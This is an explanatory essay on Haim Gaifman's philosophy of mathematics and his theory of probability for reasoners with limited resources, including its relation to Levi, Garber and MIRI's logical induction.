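Philosophers often treat realism in mathematics as the view that numbers and sets exist. Since the 1970s Gaifman had preferred to ask which questions have a definite answer, whether or not anyone can find it. If someone tosses a coin without looking at it and then tosses it again, nobody will ever know the first result, but hardly anyone doubts that there was one. In the 2012 paper he used a list of mathematical questions to sort the main positions, among them these:

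| Question | Who denies that it must have a definite answer |
|---|---|
| What is the largest prime factor of 2^(2^43,112,609) − 1? | Strict finitists, who reject extremely large numbers |
| Does a given equation have a solution in natural numbers? | Finitists and intuitionists, unless a proof they accept settles it |
| Is there an infinite set of real numbers that is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers? | Also some leading set theorists |

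He argued that a list of accepted objects does not capture these differences. A program can decide every question in the arithmetic of natural numbers with addition alone. Adding multiplication brings in Gödel's theorem and truths that may be unknowable, even though the numbers are the same.

Rejecting questions about all natural numbers also creates a problem about consistency. A system is consistent if no proof in it, however long, ends in a contradiction. Since numbers can encode proofs, the claim that a system is consistent is also a claim about all numbers, and a finitist cannot assume that it is either true or false. Gaifman said that Abraham Robinson, the sponsor of his abandoned thesis, was the only philosopher of mathematics he knew of who had faced this problem in detail. He described Robinson as a finitist "or something very near to it", though according to *Formalism 25* (2025)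 most commentators call Robinson's mature position formalism.

Gaifman thought that Gödel's theorem gives those who believe in a definite structure of natural numbers a reason to take their realism seriously, since it suggests that some truths about that structure are beyond human reach. He was more cautious about set theory. Logicians prove that its usual axioms leave a question open by building models in which the answers differ, and this may mean that there is nothing to know. Many questions in arithmetic are different. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which one can check by calculation for each number. If such a claim were false, a calculation would refute it, so a proof that the axioms cannot settle it would also show that it is true. Gaifman was more troubled that mathematicians working on an open conjecture usually cannot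 tell whether their axioms can settle it.

The proofs of the four-colour theorem and Kepler's conjecture about the densest packing of spheres rely on computer calculations too long for anyone to check by hand, and Gaifman saw this as another limit to pure thought.

Gaifman regarded strict finitism as an unfinished project that could become a coherent position. As he describes it, its numbers can be added and multiplied without limit, but not exponentiated. He used an example from Alexander Esenin-Volpin to answer the objection that there would have to be a largest number. A person's childhood has fewer than six billion heartbeats, yet none is clearly the last, since someone who is a child at one heartbeat is still a child at the next. The range of existing numbers could be vague in the same way.

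In his 2005 interview for *Formal Philosophy*, Gaifman nevertheless said he believed that even a strict finitist is committed to truths that go beyond all evidence. He gave no argument there, but he made a similar point about constructivists in *Some Thoughts and a Proposal in the Philosophy of Mathematics*. Constructivists accept that a statement about all numbers below a given bound is either true or false, because one could in principle check each number. But a short expression can name an enormous bound, and for any system of axioms, some of these statements have only proofs far too long to carry out.

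The argument seems to carry over to strict finitists who allow unlimited multiplication. Multiplying thirty tens together gives 10^30, so they have to accept this number. Checking every number up to it, at a billion a second, would take about 30 trillion years. If a statement about these numbers can't be settled by a much shorter proof, the strict finitist must either accept that it is true or false even though no available evidence can show which, or stop assuming that statements about a finite range of accepted numbers are true or false. The second option is consistent, but it gives up more than banning very large numbers would.

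### Formal models and rational choice

In the interview, Gaifman also described formal models as meant to uncover basic mechanisms that are, in principle, at work in thinking, as the logical systems of George Boole and Gottlob Frege did for reasoning. He did not think that people calculate Bayesian probabilities or judge tangled conversations by running his pointer procedure. One of his examples of formal modelling was a 2004 paper on probability for reasoners with limited resources. He distinguished such modelling from philosophy that merely has to handle technical material, which is how he classed his own paper on Gödel.

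The decision theory he developed with Liu makes weaker assumptions than Leonard Savage's. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage described an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences among acts obey certain postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility, with probabilities for the states and utilities for the consequences. To derive the utilities, he also needed the *constant-act assumption* that, for every consequence, some act produces it in every state. If "staying dry in a downpour" is a consequence, some act must produce it even under a cloudless sky. Gaifman and Liu addressed this problem in *Context-Dependent Utilities* (2015). In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018), they showed that two constant acts are enough for acts with finitely many possible consequences,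 as long as the agent prefers one of the two to the other. They also removed Savage's requirement that the agent's events include all countably infinite combinations of events. Their idealised agent therefore needs preferences over a much smaller and more realistic set of acts.

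## Probabilities for arithmetical statements: the 2004 paper and its later use

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne included 2^67 − 1 in a list of prime numbers, the numbers above 1 that have no divisors except 1 and themselves. He was wrong. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that the number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented them:

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

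The mistake was hard to avoid with pen and paper. A rule of Pierre de Fermat's implies that every prime factor of this number is 1 more than a multiple of 134, and the smaller factor is the 1,445,580th number of that form. Someone who tested one of these numbers a minute, ten hours a day, would have needed more than six years to reach it. Until the factor is found, it seems reasonable to give Mersenne's claim some probability between 0 and 1.

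In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (*Synthese*, 2004), Gaifman used Mersenne's belief to show that theories of probability, including his own of 1964, do not allow for such beliefs. Under the usual rules, a sentence that contradicts the axioms of arithmetic has probability 0. Cole's multiplication shows that Mersenne's claim contradicts them, so the claim has probability 0 whether or not anyone has done the multiplication. Even the weaker rules of Mercier and colleagues give it probability 0, because its negation is a theorem of Peano arithmetic.

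Such rules assume *logical omniscience*, the idealisation that a reasoner believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Mersenne faced *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about statements that proof or calculation would settle but that the reasoner has not yet worked out. Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with his theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. He suspected that a theory that allowed for the effort of thinking would run into paradox, but he could not prove it.

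### Local proofs

Gaifman's proposal starts from a finite set of sentences, which can be called S. These are the sentences that the reasoner can take into account in a given situation. The reasoner assigns each of them a number from 0 to 1, and the rules of probability apply only inside S. A *local proof* is a proof all of whose steps lie in S. The main rules are then:

- A sentence with a local proof has probability 1.
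- If B has a local proof from A, then Pr(B) is at least Pr(A).
- If A, B and "A or B" are all in S, and there is a local proof that A and B exclude each other, then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

Suppose S contains Mersenne's claim and the sentence "2^66 × (2^67 − 1) is a perfect number", meaning it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. S also contains Euclid's result that this sentence is true if Mersenne's claim is. The sentence then has a one-step local proof from Mersenne's claim, so a reasoner who gives the claim a probability of 0.3 must give the sentence at least 0.3. Nothing in S requires either probability to be 0. But if the reasoner adds Cole's factors and all the steps of the multiplication, S will contain a local proof that Mersenne was wrong, and the probability of his claim must be 0.

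The sentences in S also generate an algebra. Two sentences count as the same element if each has a local proof from the other, and "and", "or" and "not" combine elements as usual. If arithmetical sentences instead counted as the same whenever they had the same truth value, there would be only two elements, with probabilities 1 and 0. The local algebra can have many more, because sentences with the same truth value are different elements unless each has a local proof from the other.

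Gaifman explained why one can't simply keep all the sentences of the language and ignore any proof longer than, say, 1,000 steps. Suppose the shortest proof of B from A takes 600 steps, the shortest proof of C from B also takes 600, and the shortest proof of C from A takes 1,200. Under this limit, A implies B and B implies C, but A does not imply C, so implication is no longer transitive. But if Pr(A) is at most Pr(B) and Pr(B) is at most Pr(C), then Pr(A) is still at most Pr(C), just as if the long proof counted.

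This brings omniscience back, because one can cut any long proof into short stretches and join everything proved by the end of each stretch into a single conjunction. Each conjunction follows from the previous one by a short proof, so if the axioms have probability 1, so does the conclusion, however long the full proof is. Local proofs avoid both problems. Joining a local proof of B from A to a local proof of C from B gives a local proof of C from A, so implication stays transitive. And a long chain of inferences does not affect the probabilities if S lacks some of its steps.

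The theory puts few limits on the probabilities. In the example, 0.3 and 0.6 are equally acceptable for Mersenne's claim. It is also unclear how the probabilities should change when S grows. Ordinary updating handles new evidence about sentences that already have probabilities, but a larger S can connect those sentences in new ways and rule out an assignment that was acceptable before.

### Hacking and Garber

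In his interview for *Formal Philosophy*, Gaifman named two earlier proposals for bringing limited resources into probability theory. One was Ian Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), a response to Savage. Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as a particular person knows. Someone may know A and know that A implies B without yet knowing B, and until she draws the conclusion, she can give B a probability below 1. Logical facts constrain her probabilities only once she knows them. This describes Mersenne's position well, but it offers little structure because it depends on which facts a person has noticed. Gaifman's reasoner has to respect every local proof, so she can fail to meet the standard set by S.

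Daniel Garber's 1983 paper, "Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory", addressed a puzzle about how evidence that is already known can support a new theory. Astronomers had known since the 19th century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for the difference, and this counted strongly in favour of his theory. But the shift already had probability 1, and conditioning on something with probability 1 changes nothing. Garber answered that Einstein had learned something else, that his theory (T) implies the shift (E). Garber added "T implies E" to the language as a new basic sentence, which can have any probability until someone works out whether it is true.

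Garber's reasoner is still omniscient about how "and", "or" and "not" combine the basic sentences. This is a demanding assumption, because 300 basic sentences have about 10^90 combinations of truth values. In Gaifman's theory, even a logical truth that depends only on these connectives need not get probability 1 unless it has a local proof. He also does not need a new sentence for each implication, because the local proofs determine which implications the probabilities must respect.

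### A probable prime

Gaifman's main example comes from computer science, where a program often has to determine whether a large number N is prime without looking for factors. Simple tests use Fermat's theorem that if N is prime and b is a smaller positive number, then b^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 9 and b = 2, the power is 256 and the remainder is 4, which shows that 9 is composite even though 2 does not divide it. Michael Rabin's 1980 test adds a further check. A prime N passes Rabin's test for every b, and a composite N fails it for at least 3/4 of the possible values of b.

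Suppose a program picks ten numbers at random and none of them exposes N. If N is prime, this was certain to happen. If N is composite, the chance was at most (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. Suppose also that the reasoner gave "N is prime" a prior probability of at least 1/1000. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of composite to prime after the tests are at most

999 × 4^(−10) = 999/1,048,576 < 1/1,024 = 2^(−10).

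The probability that N is prime is therefore above 1 − 2^(−10), or about 0.999. The prior is conservative for many numbers of practical interest, because about one in ln N of the numbers close to N is prime, and this proportion falls to 1/1000 only when N has about 435 digits.

The figure 4^(−10) bounds the chance that a composite number passes all ten tests. People often misread it as the chance that a number that has passed is composite when they say that N is prime "with error 4^(−10)". Calculating that chance requires a prior for "N is prime". If the prior were one in a million and composite numbers passed with the maximum chance, N would still have a probability of about 49% of being composite after passing all ten tests. If arithmetic allows only the priors 0 and 1, the tests cannot change either of them.

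A critic could avoid this conclusion by interpreting the prior as a frequency. If a program draws N at random from a known range, the calculation bounds the proportion of composites among the numbers that pass, with no need for logical uncertainty. But this does not help with a particular number that nobody drew at random, such as 2^67 − 1.

In the interview, Gaifman suggested that philosophers should also study a wider notion of proof, in which a proof is any object that justifies belief in a statement, perhaps only with high probability. He gave two examples from computer science. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that, for example, an equation has a solution, without revealing anything else. The second party asks questions that depend on random numbers, and more rounds of questions bring the probability closer to 1. A probabilistically checkable proof is encoded so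 that checking a small random sample of it is enough to detect errors with high probability.

### The cost of finding out, and the dispute with Levi

Gaifman used marked stones to argue that the effort of computing counts in the same way as the effort of experiment. One way to spell out the comparison is to imagine a long row of covered stones, some of them marked, and a bet on whether the number of marked stones is even. Uncovering them all takes time, and everyone agrees that a person who has not done so can be uncertain. If she then learns that a stone is marked exactly when its position in the row is a prime number, she can settle the bet either by uncovering the stones or by calculating, and the calculation may take longer. It would be strange if her uncertainty were reasonable before she uncovered the stones but a defect before she did the calculation.

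One could reply that uncovering a stone gives her new information, while a calculation only draws out what she already accepted. The philosopher Isaac Levi, Gaifman's colleague at Columbia, had built a similar distinction into his theory of belief. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, illustrates it with a person who believes that Nancy is south of Hamburg and learns from a map that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. She is now committed to believing that Nancy is south of Helsinki, even if she has not thought of it. When she does, her *performance* improves, but her *commitments* stay the same. Levi allowed that people fall short of their commitments because they cannot calculate well enough, or because emotion or distraction prevents them.

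On this view, anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to rejecting Mersenne's claim. Gaifman denied that people are committed to all the consequences of their beliefs. Levi compared such commitments to promises, with some reservations, and the comparison seems to help Gaifman. People who promise something normally know what would count as keeping the promise. Mersenne could not have known that he was committed to rejecting his claim without doing a calculation that was beyond him.

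But Levi's view does explain why nobody treats Cole's factors as a new discovery about the world. The factors show that Mersenne's belief conflicted with principles he already held. The more serious weakness is that the theory of commitments gives no advice to someone who has to act before the calculation is finished. Olsson notes that the theory describes changes between ideal states, in which a person meets all her commitments, and leaves the problem of how to reach such a state to a separate study. Gaifman's local probabilities address part of that problem. Levi also held that a person should have a single standard of what is possible at any one time, for both theory and practice, whereas Gaifman lets the set S, and with it the probabilities, change with the context.

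Levi replied in *Gaifman* (2004), which follows Gaifman's paper in the same issue. He also replied there to Frederic Schick, Jaakko Hintikka, Amartya Sen and Teddy Seidenfeld, but his fourteen-page reply to Gaifman is much longer than any of those four (dblp, *Synthese, Volume 140*). Levi returned to the subject in *Deductive closure* (2012), which briefly reviews his disagreement with Henry Kyburg over whether full beliefs should include all their logical consequences.

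### Later use

Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane discussed the problem in "What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?" (2012). Unlike Gaifman, they kept the ordinary standard, by which a probability of 0.3 for Mersenne's claim is incoherent, and asked how incoherent it is. They measured this by the loss that an opponent can force on the reasoner, relative to the amount at stake. Someone who pays 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if 2^67 − 1 is prime is sure to lose 30 cents, but someone whose probability is 0.01 would pay only one cent and lose that. This method can compare reasoners who all fall short of omniscience. But it measures them against the right answer, which they may have no means of finding, while Gaifman's standard depends only on what is in S.

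Writers on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI research, have discussed whether a sure loss is a sign of irrationality. Suppose a reasoner does not know that A implies B. She gives A a probability of 1/2 and "A and B" a probability of 1/4. An opponent who knows the implication pays her 75 cents for two tickets, one worth a dollar if A is false and the other worth a dollar if A and B are both true. Exactly one ticket must pay, so the opponent gains 25 cents. But an opponent who had learned from observation that A never occurs without B could make the same profit. Such a loss may therefore show only that the opponent knows more. This fits Gaifman's view that logical and empirical ignorance deserve the same treatment.

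In "Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty" (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley illustrated the difference between two kinds of ignorance with a machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. One observer does not know how the machine works. Another has the full plans but has not worked out where the ball will go. They asked how an AI system in the second observer's position should assign probabilities.

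Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the same institute gave the best-known answer in "Logical Induction" (2016). They treated probabilities as prices in a market. Each day the market sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences of a formal language, while a separate program gradually proves theorems. Traders, programs that run reasonably fast, buy and sell sentences at these prices. A *logical inductor* is a market in which no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

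Suppose a fast program can generate an endless list of theorems whose proofs take a long time to find. If the market kept pricing them at 0.5, a trader could buy each one and collect a dollar when its proof arrived. An unexploitable market must therefore come to price these theorems close to 1 long before their proofs appear. If no fast method can predict a sequence of digits far along in π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market, although their algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

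Both this theory and Gaifman's allow intermediate probabilities for settled questions. Gaifman's probabilities satisfy the rules of probability exactly within S, but he did not explain in general how to choose or improve them. A logical inductor improves its prices by learning, but on any given day they may violate those rules. The prices become consistent only in the limit, and the theory gives no estimate of how soon they will be reliable about a particular sentence.

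Logical inductors also violate the Gaifman condition. One that works with the axioms of Peano arithmetic does so for the sentence "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from these axioms". The axioms prove each instance, so its probability tends to 1. They do not prove the general sentence, and a logical inductor's probability for any unprovable sentence stays below 1 in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues called the condition "Gaifman inductivity" and accepted that their theory does not meet it. Probabilities that met it would have to converge to arithmetical truth, so a computer could not approximate them.

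Logical omniscience remained an open problem in 2026. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considered a chess player who knows all the opponent's possible moves but does not see that one of them leads to checkmate. Schwarz argued that the player has all the necessary information but has not put it together, and that explaining this requires a model of how agents store and retrieve information. Gaifman's theory has no such model, because it takes the set S as given.

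Gaifman's finite set of sentences could still be useful for the next step that Mercier and colleagues proposed, in which a reasoner only has to be able to draw single inferences from what it has learned. Repeated single inferences can lead from the axioms to every theorem, so a workable version would need to limit how often the reasoner draws them, and Gaifman's set is one way to do that.
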